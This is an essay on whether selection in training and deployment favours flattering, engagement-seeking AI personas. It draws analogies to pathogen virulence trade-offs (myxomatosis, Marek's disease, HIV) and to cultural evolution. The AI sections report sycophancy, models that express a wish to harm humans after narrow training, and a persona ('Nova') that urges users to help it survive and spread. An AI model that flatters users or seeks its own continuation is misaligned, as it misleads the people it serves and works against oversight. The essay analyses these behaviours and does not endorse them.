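# Selection for flattery and engagement in deployed AI personas

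## What selection needs, and what in an AI persona could be selected

A company tests two new versions of its AI chatbot on a sample of users. One version praises people's work more than it deserves. Users rate that version higher and come back more often, so the company releases it to everyone. Does repeating this process make flattery more common in AI systems over time?

Something close to this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that had done well with test users, then withdrew it within days because it flattered too much. Flattery here means praise beyond what a user's work or conduct merits. It is one form of sycophancy, the wider tendency to agree with or validate a user when the facts or the situation call for correction. Biologists study a similar loop in pathogens, where the strains that spread best can do their hosts more harm.

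The comparison combines three claims: that people's reactions favour flattering systems, that later systems inherit the flattery, and that the harm to users eventually limits its spread. Some of these can be true while others are false. For example, users might strongly favour a trait that no later model inherits, in which case the trait would not build up from one model to the next.

### How developers make a model, and what a persona is

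Chatbots run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting what comes next. A model's predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pre-training, a developer trains the model to predict the next words of books, news articles, code and forum conversations, until it can continue almost any document in almost any voice. Such a model already works as a crude assistant if someone formats the text as a dialogue and has the model write the assistant's lines.

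Developers then train it further on dialogues, a phase called post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example responses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. People, or an automated judge, compare two or more responses to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these records, called preference data, to train a separate reward model that scores responses. The chatbot's model then produces new responses, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. If the raters tend to prefer answers that praise them, the reward model will tend to score such answers higher, whether or not anyone wanted it to.

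A persona is the character a model presents in conversation, either the default assistant or one shaped by a user's prompt. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A shorter version for general readers, Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, compares the Assistant to Hamlet, whose goals and personality we can sensibly discuss even though he is not real.

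On this account, a training example is evidence about what sort of character would respond that way, so its effects can extend well beyond the behaviour in the example. Marks and colleagues point to experiments in which models trained to write insecure code went on to express a wish to harm humans. This broader change did not appear when the requests openly asked for insecure code. If flattery works the same way, a model that earns high scores for praising weak poems may come to play a people-pleaser, who would also agree with false claims. Raters would then be selecting for a broader trait than the behaviour they saw.

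It is unclear how much of a chatbot's behaviour the persona explains. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure, and the essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls persona theory an incomplete model even of current systems. In the persona selection model, "selection" means that training settles on one character out of a range the model can already play. This does not require selection in the biological sense, in which some characters in a population would leave more copies than others.

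### The conditions for selection

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the standard biological account of what selection needs. He reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ, the different types survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations. While all three hold, the population evolves. Lewontin deliberately left the mechanism of inheritance open, so it can be genetic or cultural.

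Selection doesn't require living things either. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues, who mixed an RNA molecule with a copying enzyme and raw materials. Copying errors produced mutants, and some mutants took over. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows copying. With the chemical present, it doubled every 2.0 minutes, compared with 4.1 for the original type. Without the chemical, both types doubled every 1.0 minutes, so the mutant had no advantage. A trait's fitness therefore depends on its setting. Flattery might be an advantage when users judge a chatbot by a quick rating, but not when they check its answers against an exam key.

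Dan Hendrycks applied Lewontin's conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that AI agents differ in their algorithms and data, that developers adapt new agents from earlier ones, and that more accurate, cheap or self-preserving agents are more likely to displace others. AI systems can plausibly meet the three conditions, but it takes measurement to find out how strongly they meet them and for which traits.

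### The Price equation

The tool for measuring it is an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. Let z be the value of a trait and w the fitness of whatever carries it, meaning the number of copies it leaves. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes the change in the trait's mean from one generation to the next as

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where a bar marks a mean. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when carriers with more of the trait leave more copies. Dividing it by mean fitness gives the part of the change that selection accounts for. The other term averages Δz, the difference between a carrier and its own copies, and gives more weight to carriers with many copies. It takes in everything that happens to the trait during copying.

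In a population of 100 chatbot versions, 50 flatter. The trait value z is 1 for a version that flatters and 0 for one that does not, so the mean of z is the share of flatterers, 0.50. A version's fitness, w, is the number of copies it leaves, which is three if it flatters and two if it does not. Mean fitness is therefore 2.5. The covariance of w and z is the mean of their product, 1.5, minus the product of their means, 2.5 × 0.50 = 1.25, which gives 0.25. Dividing this by mean fitness gives a change of 0.10, so the share of flatterers rises from 0.50 to 0.60. Counting the copies gives the same share, 150 out of 250.

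If a tenth of the flattering versions' copies lose the trait, perhaps because further training removes it, the copying term becomes 0.5 × 3 × (−0.1)/2.5 = −0.06, and the share ends at 0.54, or 135 copies out of 250. The 15 copies that lost the trait still count as descendants of flatterers, because Frank insists that the equation groups descendants by their ancestor, whatever their own traits. If one copy in six lost the trait, the two terms would cancel and the share would stay at 0.50, even though users favoured flattery as much as before.

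This calculation covers a single round of copying. Predicting later rounds requires more assumptions, because the equation alone does not determine future fitness. If the three-to-two advantage and the one-in-ten loss held in every round, the share would climb and level off at 0.70; with no loss, it would approach 1. But users may tire of flattery once every chatbot offers it, which would shrink the advantage.

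*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) shows that the covariance equals the trait's variance times the slope of fitness on the trait. In the example, the variance is 0.25 and the slope is one extra copy. If every version flattered, the variance would be zero, and selection could not change the share, however strong users' preferences were. The equation is useful because it defines which part of a change counts as selection. Critics such as Nowak and van Veelen complain that it is a tautology. Frank had himself called it a mathematical tautology, and Gardner agrees that it predicts nothing without a model of the particular case.

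### What people and companies could copy or keep

The example referred loosely to copies of a chatbot. Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, which pass on copies of themselves, from interactors, which do well or badly in their environment. In David Hull's definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection*, selection occurs when the success or failure of interactors determines which replicators persist. A persona is an interactor, because users talk to it and like it or leave it. The replicator is whatever users or a company can copy to bring the character back, such as a text or a set of weights, and there are at least five candidates.

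| Copied or kept | What varies | What passes on | Who selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses during training | Several answers to one request | Adjusted weights that make similar answers likelier | Raters, and the reward model that stands in for them |
| Whole model versions | The weights of the candidate versions | Those weights, if the next version starts from them | Company staff, guided by tests and user reactions |
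| Shared prompts | The wording | The text, whole or edited | Users who reuse a prompt and pass it on |
| Training texts | Published conversations and talk about chatbots | Patterns that a later model learns from the text | People who post and share, and developers who filter the data |
| Companies' methods | Rating guidelines, reward designs, release tests | The practice, through staff, publications and imitation | Managers, and the customers who reward the company |

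Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, distinguish subset selection, which keeps some members of a set and discards the rest, from generative selection, which copies the survivors with new variation. Bankruptcies thin out an industry by subset selection, and a company uses the same process when it builds four candidate models and releases one. Each round of subset selection reduces variation, and the process stops if nothing replenishes it. Flattery can accumulate from release to release only if the developer builds several new candidates from the winner or from data from its conversations.

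Selection among responses during training is less familiar because the responses themselves aren't kept. Training adjusts the model's weights to make similar responses more likely, so the next batch contains more of them. The Price equation still applies, since it only requires comparing the share of flattering responses before and after. Training may also favour something other than a persona. Marks and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a model to maximise engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the product. The model might learn to search through its characters for one that holds the current user's attention. The mechanism that switches between characters would then promote engagement, though no single character would be seeking it.

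Prompts come closest to the textbook definition of a replicator. A user copies the text, perhaps changes a line, and posts it again. This happened in 2025 with prompts for "spiral" personas, characters that talk mystically about their own awakening.

Personas can also spread through training texts, though more slowly. The Alignment Forum essay *Selection pressures on LM personas* describes a character, often called Nova, that tells users it wants to survive and asks them to spread the word. People discuss Nova online, later models train on the discussion, and users come to expect such characters. The essay contrasts Nova with a hypothetical character, Stella, that asks users to delete the conversation and never mention it. Stella could be just as common in private chats and still leave almost nothing for the next model to learn from. The essay also notes that Meta's LLaMa models readily produce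 "Sydney", the notorious persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. This is evidence that models can inherit a character through texts, but it doesn't establish that attention-seeking characters have become more common relative to quiet ones. That would be hard to measure because characters like Stella leave so little public record.

Inheritance is hard to trace among companies' methods, because a laboratory can adopt a competitor's reward design without descending from that competitor. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, class such borrowing as horizontal transmission and argue that natural selection weakens as lineages mix. Borrowing could increase or reduce flattery, since it can spread a method that produces flattery across the industry in a year and can spread a method that corrects it just as quickly.

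Selection at one level can also oppose selection at another. In Lewontin's example, a mutant particle in the fungus *Aspergillus* displaces the normal particle inside a cell, but a fungus with only the mutant dies. Similarly, flattering responses might keep winning comparisons in training but produce a model that its company then withdraws.

### Selection, design and traits that were there already

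Selection can operate even when companies choose their models deliberately. Hodgson and Knudsen note that Darwin used the breeder's deliberate choices to illustrate natural selection. The dispute is about how much the deliberation changes the outcome. In reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more it is directed by agents with foresight, and that AI development resembles domestication, in which breeders can favour docility. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction, which Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, summarise as one between human-controlled "breeder" settings and open "ecosystem" settings. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts the distinction but thinks the three overstate how near the dangerous kind of evolution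 is. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) invoke the precautionary principle in *Reply to Boudry*.

That dispute concerns AI systems that might one day reproduce without human control, but selection can favor flattery even when humans are in control. Domestication is reassuring about aggression because breeders notice and dislike it, whereas flattery pleases the people whose approval decides which traits stay. Their control therefore offers little protection against it.

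Flattery can also increase through design alone, as when a company instructs every version of its chatbot to be warm and full of praise. No versions are compared and none is copied more than another, so the covariance in the Price equation is zero and the whole change is in the copying term. Real cases will often mix design and selection, as when staff see that a flattering version tested well and write its manner into the instructions for the next version.

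Alternatively, the trait may have been common from the start. Pre-training text is full of people who flatter each other. Marks and colleagues cite work by Templeton and others that found internal features for sycophancy that are active on such text and make the Assistant sycophantic when researchers inject them. So the capacity for sycophancy predates any user's rating, though the finding doesn't establish how often the model would show it before post-training. *Selection pressures on LM personas* suggests that much apparent sycophancy occurs because the model predicts a conversation partner who shares the user's opinions, since people who share opinions often talk to each other.

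A high rate of flattery in a released model is weak evidence of selection. Showing selection requires the rate before and after the supposed selection, and a reason to think that flattering versions left more copies because they flattered. Hodgson and Knudsen give the example of a reindeer herd. A wolverine that catches the slow animals and an avalanche that buries animals at random are likely to affect the herd very differently, but someone who knows only the survival rates cannot tell whether selection, migration or something else produced them. The workshop report *Natural Selection beyond Life?* warns that with few candidates, luck alone can produce a covariance between a trait and the number of copies. A flattering version may also leave more copies because it is faster or more accurate. The cleanest check is an A/B test that gives randomly chosen groups of users versions differing in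 flattery and as little else as possible, then compares the users' reactions.

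## How transmission shapes the harm a pathogen does

Parasites often harm the organisms they live on, so biologists have studied how selection acts on this harmful trait. (Parasites here include viruses and bacteria as well as worms, and a pathogen is a parasite that causes disease.) In *Virulence-driven trade-offs in disease transmission*, Acevedo, Dillemuth and colleagues (2019) write that there is little evidence that new diseases grow milder with time, and that some grow worse for a while. For much of the twentieth century, however, most biologists expected parasites to become mild given enough time. A parasite that kills its host destroys its own food supply, so they reasoned that gentler strains should last longer and that a deadly disease was probably a recent one. The 2019 paper traces this "avirulence hypothesis" to a 1904 paper by Smith and attributes its decline to lack of support.

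Two papers in the early 1980s gave reasons to expect otherwise. Roy Anderson and Robert May (1982) studied myxomatosis, a viral disease of rabbits. Rabbits recovered sooner from the milder strains, so a strain that spared its host was not necessarily infectious for longer. Paul Ewald (1983) argued that diseases carried by insects are often severe because a mosquito can carry a parasite away from a patient who is too ill to get up. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, credit these papers with the trade-off hypothesis, which now dominates the field. Faster multiplication inside the host makes transmission more likely, but it also kills the host sooner. Selection should therefore favour the level of harm, or virulence, at which the loss of host lifetime would cancel any further gain in transmission.

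### The basic model

Suppose one infected host arrives in a population where nobody else has the disease, and infects b others a year for as long as it stays infectious. Infected hosts die of the disease at a rate a, which is the virulence. They also stop being infectious for all other reasons, such as recovery or an unrelated death, at a rate d. The average infection then lasts 1/(d + a) years, and the number of hosts that the first one infects is

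R0 = b/(d + a)

This is the basic reproduction number, R0, which has the same role here as fitness has in the Price equation. If b does not depend on a, R0 is highest when a is zero, as in the old belief that pathogens evolve to be mild.

Under the trade-off hypothesis b depends on a, and the shape of that dependence decides the outcome. If transmission rises in a straight line with virulence, R0 goes on rising too, and selection favours the most lethal strain available, as *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* points out. But transmission may level off, perhaps because a host that sheds a lot of virus already infects nearly everyone it meets. A simple curve with this shape is b(a) = Ba/(k + a), where B is the highest possible transmission rate and k is the virulence at which transmission reaches half of B. Putting this into the formula gives

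R0 = Ba/((k + a)(d + a)) = B/(a + kd/a + k + d)

In the last denominator, only a and kd/a change with virulence. Their product is always kd, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens when a² = kd. The best virulence for the parasite is therefore the square root of kd.

With k = 0.4, d = 0.1 and B = 1.5, the optimum is 0.2. The table compares it with a milder and a deadlier strain.

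| Virulence, a | New infections a year, b(a) | Average duration in years, 1/(d + a) | R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.17 | 6.7 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 3.3 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.1 | 1.11 |

An infection with the mild strain lasts six times as long as one with the deadly strain but infects a sixth as many hosts a year, so a case of either leads to the same number of new cases. At the original supply of uninfected hosts, that number is 1.11. A case of the intermediate strain produces 1.67, and that strain can displace the other two. It spreads until the supply of uninfected hosts falls to 1/1.67, or 60%, of the original level, where each case just replaces itself. At that supply, a case of either other strain produces only 1.11 × 0.6 = 0.67 new cases, so both die out.

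This argument assumes that the disease has reached a steady state. Early in an epidemic, when almost every host is still uninfected, the strain whose cases multiply fastest wins. Cases multiply at a rate of b(a) − d − a, which, with the same numbers, peaks at a virulence of about 0.37, nearly twice the long-run optimum. Cressler and colleagues describe an experiment by Berngruber and others that found a shift of this kind in lambda, a virus that infects bacteria. Lambda can burst a cell and infect others, or it can insert itself into the cell's genome and pass to the daughter cells. A strain that mostly burst cells dominated early on, and a gentler strain won as infection became common. The team had predicted this course quantitatively with a mathematical model.

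### What moves the optimum

The formula implies that a shorter host life favours more harm, because a parasite loses little by killing a host that would soon have died anyway. If predators or other diseases raise d from 0.1 to 0.4, the optimum doubles to 0.4. Cressler and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers passed parasites between hosts and varied how long the hosts lived. Parasites whose hosts died early evolved to be more lethal. However, when Ebert and Mangin replaced 80% of a host population, virulence fell. Gandon and colleagues later modelled that experiment and attributed the fall to heavy mortality reducing competition between strains inside the same host.

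Such competition can push virulence above the optimum in the basic model, which allows only one strain per host. If two strains share a host, one that multiplies slowly keeps the host alive for its rival as well. The faster strain can use up the host's resources first and account for most of the transmission. In rodent malaria, the most virulent strain dominated mixed infections. The effect is weaker when the strains are closely related, because a slow strain keeps the host alive for its own relatives.

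Competition can also reduce harm if the harm depends on cooperation. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* bacteria release molecules that collect iron from the host, and any nearby bacterium can use that iron. "Cheater" strains, which don't make the molecules, thrive alongside strains that do, and these mixed infections are less deadly than infections with producers alone. It is therefore hard to predict how competition will affect harm without knowing how a parasite does its damage.

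The route between hosts also affects how much harm a pathogen does, though less predictably than Ewald's argument suggests. If a parasite's spores can survive in soil or water, it should lose little when its host dies, and so can evolve to be more virulent. Biologists call this idea the Curse of the Pharaoh. In the earliest mathematical models, long-lived spores favoured virulence only while the disease was away from its steady state. In later models, the effect appeared under a wider range of conditions, for instance when the parasite leaves its host only after killing it.

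The evidence is mixed. Walther and Ewald compared 16 pathogens of the human respiratory tract and found that those that survive longer outside the body, such as the smallpox virus, kill a larger share of patients. Among 16 viruses of the bacterium *E. coli*, by contrast, the more virulent ones survived less well outside their hosts. *The roles of environmental variation and parasite survival in virulence–transmission relationships* lists 22 studies of parasites that spread through the environment, which show no common pattern. Ewald's prediction about insects also does not hold in general in mathematical models, because the outcome depends on how transmission changes as the host gets sicker.

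Experiments on transmission from parent to offspring give clearer results. A parasite that spreads this way needs its host to survive and breed. Parasites evolved to be milder when experimenters increased this kind of transmission, and more harmful when they increased spread between unrelated hosts.

### Hosts with partial protection

Some vaccines keep a host alive without stopping it from infecting others. Suppose every host in the model has a vaccine that cuts the death rate from the disease from a to a/4 but doesn't change transmission. The optimal virulence a then rises from 0.2 to 0.4, so an unvaccinated newcomer who catches the new strain dies at twice the old rate.

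*Imperfect Vaccination Can Enhance the Transmission of Highly Virulent Pathogens* (Read, Baigent and colleagues, 2015) tested the mechanism with Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens that spreads in dust from their feathers. The researchers infected 20 vaccinated and 20 unvaccinated chicks with each of five strains. The least virulent strain killed 60% of the unvaccinated birds over two months, while the two most virulent killed all of them within ten days, before they had shed much virus. Vaccinated birds shed less virus per day but survived, so over the whole infection they shed several orders of magnitude more of the most virulent strains than unvaccinated birds did.

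To check that this virus could infect other birds, the researchers housed ten infected birds with ten healthy, unvaccinated ones. Unvaccinated birds carrying either of the two deadliest strains infected none of their companions, but when the infected birds were vaccinated, all the companions caught the disease and died. A third strain took only one day longer to kill half of the unvaccinated birds and six days longer to kill all of them. The extra time let about a hundred times as much virus reach the dust, and every companion eventually became infected.

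The experiments show that vaccination lets lethal strains persist, but not that it produced them. Marek's disease became much deadlier after the 1950s, but farming changed at the same time. Read and colleagues point out that meat chickens now live half as long as they once did, which should itself favour virulence. *The industrialization of farming may be driving virulence evolution* also models the cleaning of barns between flocks, which removes virus and so acts like an additional death rate for the parasite. Bull and Antia (2022), in *Which ‘imperfect vaccines’ encourage the evolution of higher virulence?*, add that the original theory relied heavily on one form of trade-off.

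One finding seems to point the other way. According to the review *Livestock disease resilience*, unvaccinated chickens housed with vaccinated, infected birds fell ill less often than those housed with unvaccinated, infected birds. *Pathogen transmission from vaccinated hosts can cause dose-dependent reduction in virulence* attributes this to a smaller dose of virus. A smaller dose makes an illness milder without changing the virus's genes, so vaccines could protect a flock now and still favour more dangerous strains later. Vaccines that block infection or transmission altogether do not carry this risk in the basic model, and most widely used human vaccines are of that kind.

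### Myxomatosis, HIV and finches

Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits, and researchers then graded the strains they found in the wild. According to the lecture notes *evolution of virulence*, the deadliest grade killed more than 99% of infected rabbits, in under 13 days, while the mildest killed fewer than half, after more than 50 days. The deadlier strains also built up more virus in the skin, where mosquitoes pick it up, and the chance of infecting a mosquito rose in proportion. These strains therefore infected more mosquitoes per day, but for far fewer days because the rabbits died sooner.

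Virulence fell after the release, as would be expected from the trade-off for a virus that started above its optimum. Later it rose again, most likely because rabbits had evolved resistance. Read and colleagues compare this to their vaccine result, since resistant rabbits, like vaccinated hosts, survive longer while infectious. But because both the rabbits and the virus were evolving, it is hard to say how much of the history the trade-off explains.

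HIV allows a closer check, because researchers have measured both sides of the trade-off in people. After the first months of an untreated infection, the amount of virus in the blood settles at a fairly steady level, the set-point viral load, which varies up to a thousandfold between patients. *Variation in HIV-1 set-point viral load* (Fraser, Hollingsworth and colleagues, 2007) uses data from 123 men in Amsterdam to estimate how long the symptom-free phase lasts at each set-point. Its transmission rates come from Zambian couples in which one partner had HIV. The last column of the table shows the product of the two estimates.

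| Viral copies per millilitre | Symptom-free years | Transmissions a year | Expected transmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.6 | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| 10,000 | 9.7 | 0.13 | 1.3 |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 0.31 | 0.7 |

Transmission levels off at high viral loads, as the model requires. The fitted curve peaks at about 33,000 copies, fairly close to the average patient's load of about 23,000 in Amsterdam and 55,000 in Zambia. Fraser and colleagues suggested that selection had brought the virus near this peak. Selection could act on viral load only if it depended on the strain a patient caught, and they had no good evidence of that at the time. Later studies mostly attribute 20–40% of the variation in viral load to the virus's genes, according to *Attenuation of HIV severity by slightly deleterious mutations* (Longley, Fraser and colleagues, 2025).

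Another weakness was that the two sets of measurements came from different populations. In *A transmission-virulence evolutionary trade-off explains attenuation of HIV-1 in Uganda* (2016), Blanquart, Grabowski and colleagues measured transmission in 817 couples and the time to AIDS in 562 newly infected people, all from one Ugandan district. They again found a trade-off, but with an optimum viral load of about 2,500 copies, a thirteenth of the earlier figure. Viral loads in the district were above this optimum, so their model predicted a decline. The average among newly infected people did fall by about 60% between 1995 and 2012, and the trade-off accounted for roughly half of the fall. The researchers had no genetic data to confirm that the virus itself had changed. Both studies found that an intermediate viral load spreads best, but their estimates of that load differ widely.

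It is also surprising that HIV should be near any such optimum. The virus mutates quickly and infections last for years, so faster-copying variants ought to take over inside each patient, even if this shortens the patient's life and reduces later transmission. Biologists call this short-sighted evolution. Longley and colleagues used simulations to show one way HIV could avoid this. If many mutations each slow the virus very slightly, selection inside a patient acts too slowly to raise the viral load much before the virus infects someone else.

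In house finches, the trade-off appears without its usual mechanism. *Experimental evidence for stabilizing selection on virulence in a bacterial pathogen* reports on strains of bacteria that cause an eye disease in the birds. Researchers had collected the strains over 20 years of an outbreak. Strains that caused more swelling passed faster to an uninfected bird, and strains of intermediate virulence had the highest fitness. Yet the more transmissible strains did not multiply faster or reach higher numbers in the host, so something other than growth must have linked harm to transmission.

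### How general the trade-off is

Acevedo and colleagues searched 6,122 studies of animal hosts and found 29 they could use to test the hypothesis. They rescaled the data so that a slope of 1 means one measure rises by one standard deviation when the other does. Under their stricter criteria, faster multiplication went with more virulence (a slope of 0.62, from eight studies) and more transmission (0.95, from four). But the relationship between virulence and transmission, which is central to the hypothesis, had a slope of −0.02 across nine studies that met only the looser criteria. The standard error was 0.29, so a moderate positive slope is still possible. None of the relationships levelled off to a statistically significant degree.

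Defenders of the hypothesis reply that the relevant quantities are hard to measure. As Cressler and colleagues note, few experiments record rates of death and transmission, and the usual substitutes can mislead. One substitute is the share of infected hosts that die, which in the basic model is a/(d + a). That share rises if hosts recover more slowly, even if the disease kills at the same rate. *Immune variation and host ontogeny constrain pathogen virulence and transmission*, a 2026 field survey of a tapeworm in stickleback, found a curve consistent with a trade-off, but it too used a substitute, the amount of parasite in each fish. The difficulty of measurement explains why evidence is scarce without showing that the trade-off exists. It also doesn't explain away the results of Wargo, Kurath and colleagues (2021), who measured deaths and virus shedding in rainbow trout under controlled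 conditions in *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* and found that the virus did not fit the classical theory.

*Growth rate, transmission mode and virulence in human pathogens* (Leggett, Cornwallis and colleagues, 2017) reports that, across 61 human pathogens, the slower-growing ones were more virulent, the reverse of what the hypothesis seems to require. But the hypothesis concerns strains that face the same trade-off, so it applies within a species or among close relatives. Faster-growing strains of tuberculosis bacteria could be more virulent than slower-growing ones, and likewise for cholera, even if the slower-growing of the two species were the more virulent. The finding does count against using the hypothesis to explain why some diseases are worse than others.

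The harm may also be a by-product. In one sense it always is in this theory, since the parasite harms its host by using it to multiply. Damage that has no link to transmission is harder to explain. *Complex interactions in the life cycle of a simple parasite* separates harm that comes from a parasite's growth from harm that does not, such as damage by toxins. In the basic model, damage that brings no transmission only shortens the infection, so selection should remove it if mutations can do so without other disadvantages to the parasite. It may persist, however, in bacteria that live mainly in soil or water and infect animals only occasionally, because their traits evolve largely outside the host. Cressler and colleagues cite one experiment in which adapting to predators outside the host made such a parasite less virulent, and another in which starvation outside the host made a different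 one more virulent.

Finally, b(a) compresses several steps into one number. Silva, King and Koella (2025), in *Dissecting transmission to understand parasite evolution*, separate them:

V = βp × βc × Ip × (1 − μ) × βp′

Here V is the number of new infections that one infected host causes. The first three terms describe that host: how infectious its parasites are, how often it makes contact, and how long it stays infectious. The share of parasites that die between hosts is μ, and βp′ is the chance that the survivors infect the next host. Virulence could affect any of these. Suppose faster growth doubles the number of spores a host releases but cuts the share that survive outside the host from 60% to 20%. The faster strain then transmits only two-thirds as much as the slower one, even if its hosts live just as long.

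Silva and Koella found such a conflict in *Vavraia culicis*, a parasite of mosquitoes. They bred lines of it for early or late transmission, which produced different levels of virulence. They then stored the spores for up to 90 days at 4 °C or 20 °C. Spores from some lines lasted better than others because of their quality, not the temperature, and lines that grew more inside the mosquito tended to survive less well outside it. Studying the parasites only inside their hosts would not have revealed this conflict. The framework doesn't apply to parasites such as HIV that often pass directly from host to host. Silva and colleagues also leave open whether measuring the stages separately will strengthen the case for Anderson and May's trade-off.

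## How cultural traits spread at their carriers' expense

Ideas, habits and skills also pass from person to person, and some spread even though they harm the people who adopt them. For example, people learn to smoke from their friends, although smoking shortens lives. Researchers who model this process call the rate at which a trait gains new carriers its cultural fitness, which can be high whether the trait helps or harms its carriers.

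Many of these models define harm as having fewer surviving children, which is not the same as having lower welfare. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* discusses the theory that small families spread because people copied prestigious neighbours who had few children. Having fewer children lowers genetic fitness, but it does no obvious harm to parents who wanted two children and had two.

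### Routes and biases of transmission

The geneticists Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman published the first mathematical models of cultural transmission in 1973 (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024, *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*). Their 1981 book, *Cultural Transmission and Evolution*, classified the routes a trait can take: vertical, from parents to children; horizontal, between peers; and oblique, from older people other than parents, such as teachers. A new trait spreads slowly if each carrier teaches one or two people and much faster if one carrier reaches many. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016) applies this result to the internet.

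The tutorial *Model 6*, which follows the book's approach, shows why a trait spreads faster when people observe more peers. Each person looks at a few randomly chosen peers and, if at least one has the trait, adopts it with a fixed probability. Suppose that probability is 10% and 1% of people start with the trait. If everyone looks at one peer, the share rises to 1.1% after one round. If everyone looks at five, it rises to about 1.5%, because five peers are nearly five times as likely to include a carrier.

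According to the summary in *Stochasticity in cultural evolution*, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman also distinguished natural selection, which acts through births and deaths, from cultural selection, which acts through biases in what people adopt. The two can conflict, as when new people take up smoking even though it kills some smokers.

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the human ecologist Peter Richerson added more psychology in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). In models of this kind, people may prefer content that is useful or stirs strong emotions, copy whoever has prestige, or follow the majority. Any of these biases can help a harmful trait spread or persist. Someone who imitates a celebrity may pick up habits that had nothing to do with the celebrity's success. Following the majority makes it harder for a new habit to spread while it is rare, but helps it persist once it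 is common.

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, Rogers (1988) imagines an animal that can either work out the best behaviour for itself, with some fitness penalty, or copy another animal with none. In his illustrative example, an animal that learns for itself has a fitness of 1.1. A lone copier has a fitness of 1.2, even though what it copies is often out of date. Copying therefore becomes more common, and the copied information gets older, until 56% of the animals copy and their fitness has also fallen to 1.1. Selection favoured copying throughout this process, but the population ends up no fitter than if no animal copied. Rogers concluded that human culture could have evolved without being useful, not that it is useless.

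### When a harmful trait can spread

Suppose a rare trait lowers its carriers' chance of surviving each year by a fraction c, and each survivor then passes it to f new people. The number of carriers is multiplied by (1 − c)(1 + f) each year, so the trait spreads if

(1 − c)(1 + f) > 1

With c = 0.1 and f = 0.2, 100 carriers become 90 survivors in a year, who recruit 18 others. That makes 108 carriers, a growth factor of 1.08, so their number doubles in nine years. The number of carriers would stay constant if each survivor recruited only about 0.11 others a year. Even a trait that killed half its carriers every year could spread if each survivor recruited more than one new person a year.

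A trait's route of transmission determines whether it can reach those recruits. *Cultural and Biological Evolutionary Processes* (Feldman and Cavalli-Sforza, 1976) uses the same equations for a learned skill and an infection. In one version, a child can get the trait only from one particular parent, and fails to get it with probability N. If s is the trait's effect on survival, the trait can persist only if (1 + s)(1 − N) is greater than 1. A harmful trait has a negative s, so it dies out even if every carrier's child learns it. To persist, it has to spread to people outside this line of descent. Similarly, in the experiments on parasites, transmission from parent to offspring favoured milder strains.

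Recruits also run out as a trait becomes common. Enquist, Jansson and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution*, model a population in which carriers and non-carriers meet at random and can convert each other. Carriers convert others at a rate pS, non-carriers convert carriers back at a rate p0, and people die at a rate β and are replaced by newborns without the trait. The trait persists if pS is greater than p0 + β, and its share of the population then settles at

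1 − β/(pS − p0)

If β is 0.02 and pS exceeds p0 by 0.05, the trait settles at 60%. Enquist and colleagues assume that the trait doesn't affect survival. If it raised carriers' death rate to 0.03, it would settle at 40% by the same reasoning, and at 0.05 it would vanish. The trait persists as long as the net conversion rate divided by the carriers' death rate is above 1, which is the same condition as R0 > 1 in the basic pathogen model.

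The model predicts the spread of traits that make their carriers more persuasive, such as skill in argument or a display of wealth. When a person can hold only one of several such traits, the one that converts people fastest prevails, whether or not it benefits its carriers. Traits that affect how people receive information instead evolve to make their carriers harder to persuade. Distrust of strangers, for instance, can last because it makes a person harder to convert to anything else, including trust.

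### Why useless remedies can win

Sometimes a trait spreads because it fails to help. Tanaka, Kendal and Laland (2009), in *From Traditional Medicine to Witchcraft*, model sick people who use a remedy in front of others. Observers copy the remedy without judging whether it works. Users abandon it sooner if it leaves them ill for longer. In the simplest version, people display the remedy only while they are ill, so the number of converts per user is the rate of conversion divided by the combined rate at which users recover, abandon the remedy or die.

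The table uses their rate of 12 conversions a year and their average recovery time of two months without any effective treatment. The abandonment rates are close to theirs. The table leaves out deaths because they are too rare to change the results.

| Effect of the remedy | Recovery rate per year | Abandonment rate per year | Converts per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevents recovery | 0 | 40 | 0.3 |
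| Halves the recovery rate | 3 | 8.9 | 1.0 |
| None | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Doubles the recovery rate | 12 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The useless remedy gains the most converts because the effective one cures people before many others have seen them use it, and patients soon drop the harmful ones. As in the trade-off hypothesis, the intermediate value, here of efficacy, spreads best, but harmful remedies are limited mainly because users give them up rather than because users die.

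If custom keeps people using a remedy that isn't working, the remedy that spreads best can be one that slows recovery. Effective remedies do better if people keep recommending them after they recover, or if the illness recurs and gives people more occasions to display the cure. They would probably also do better among real patients, some of whom must notice whether a neighbour got well.

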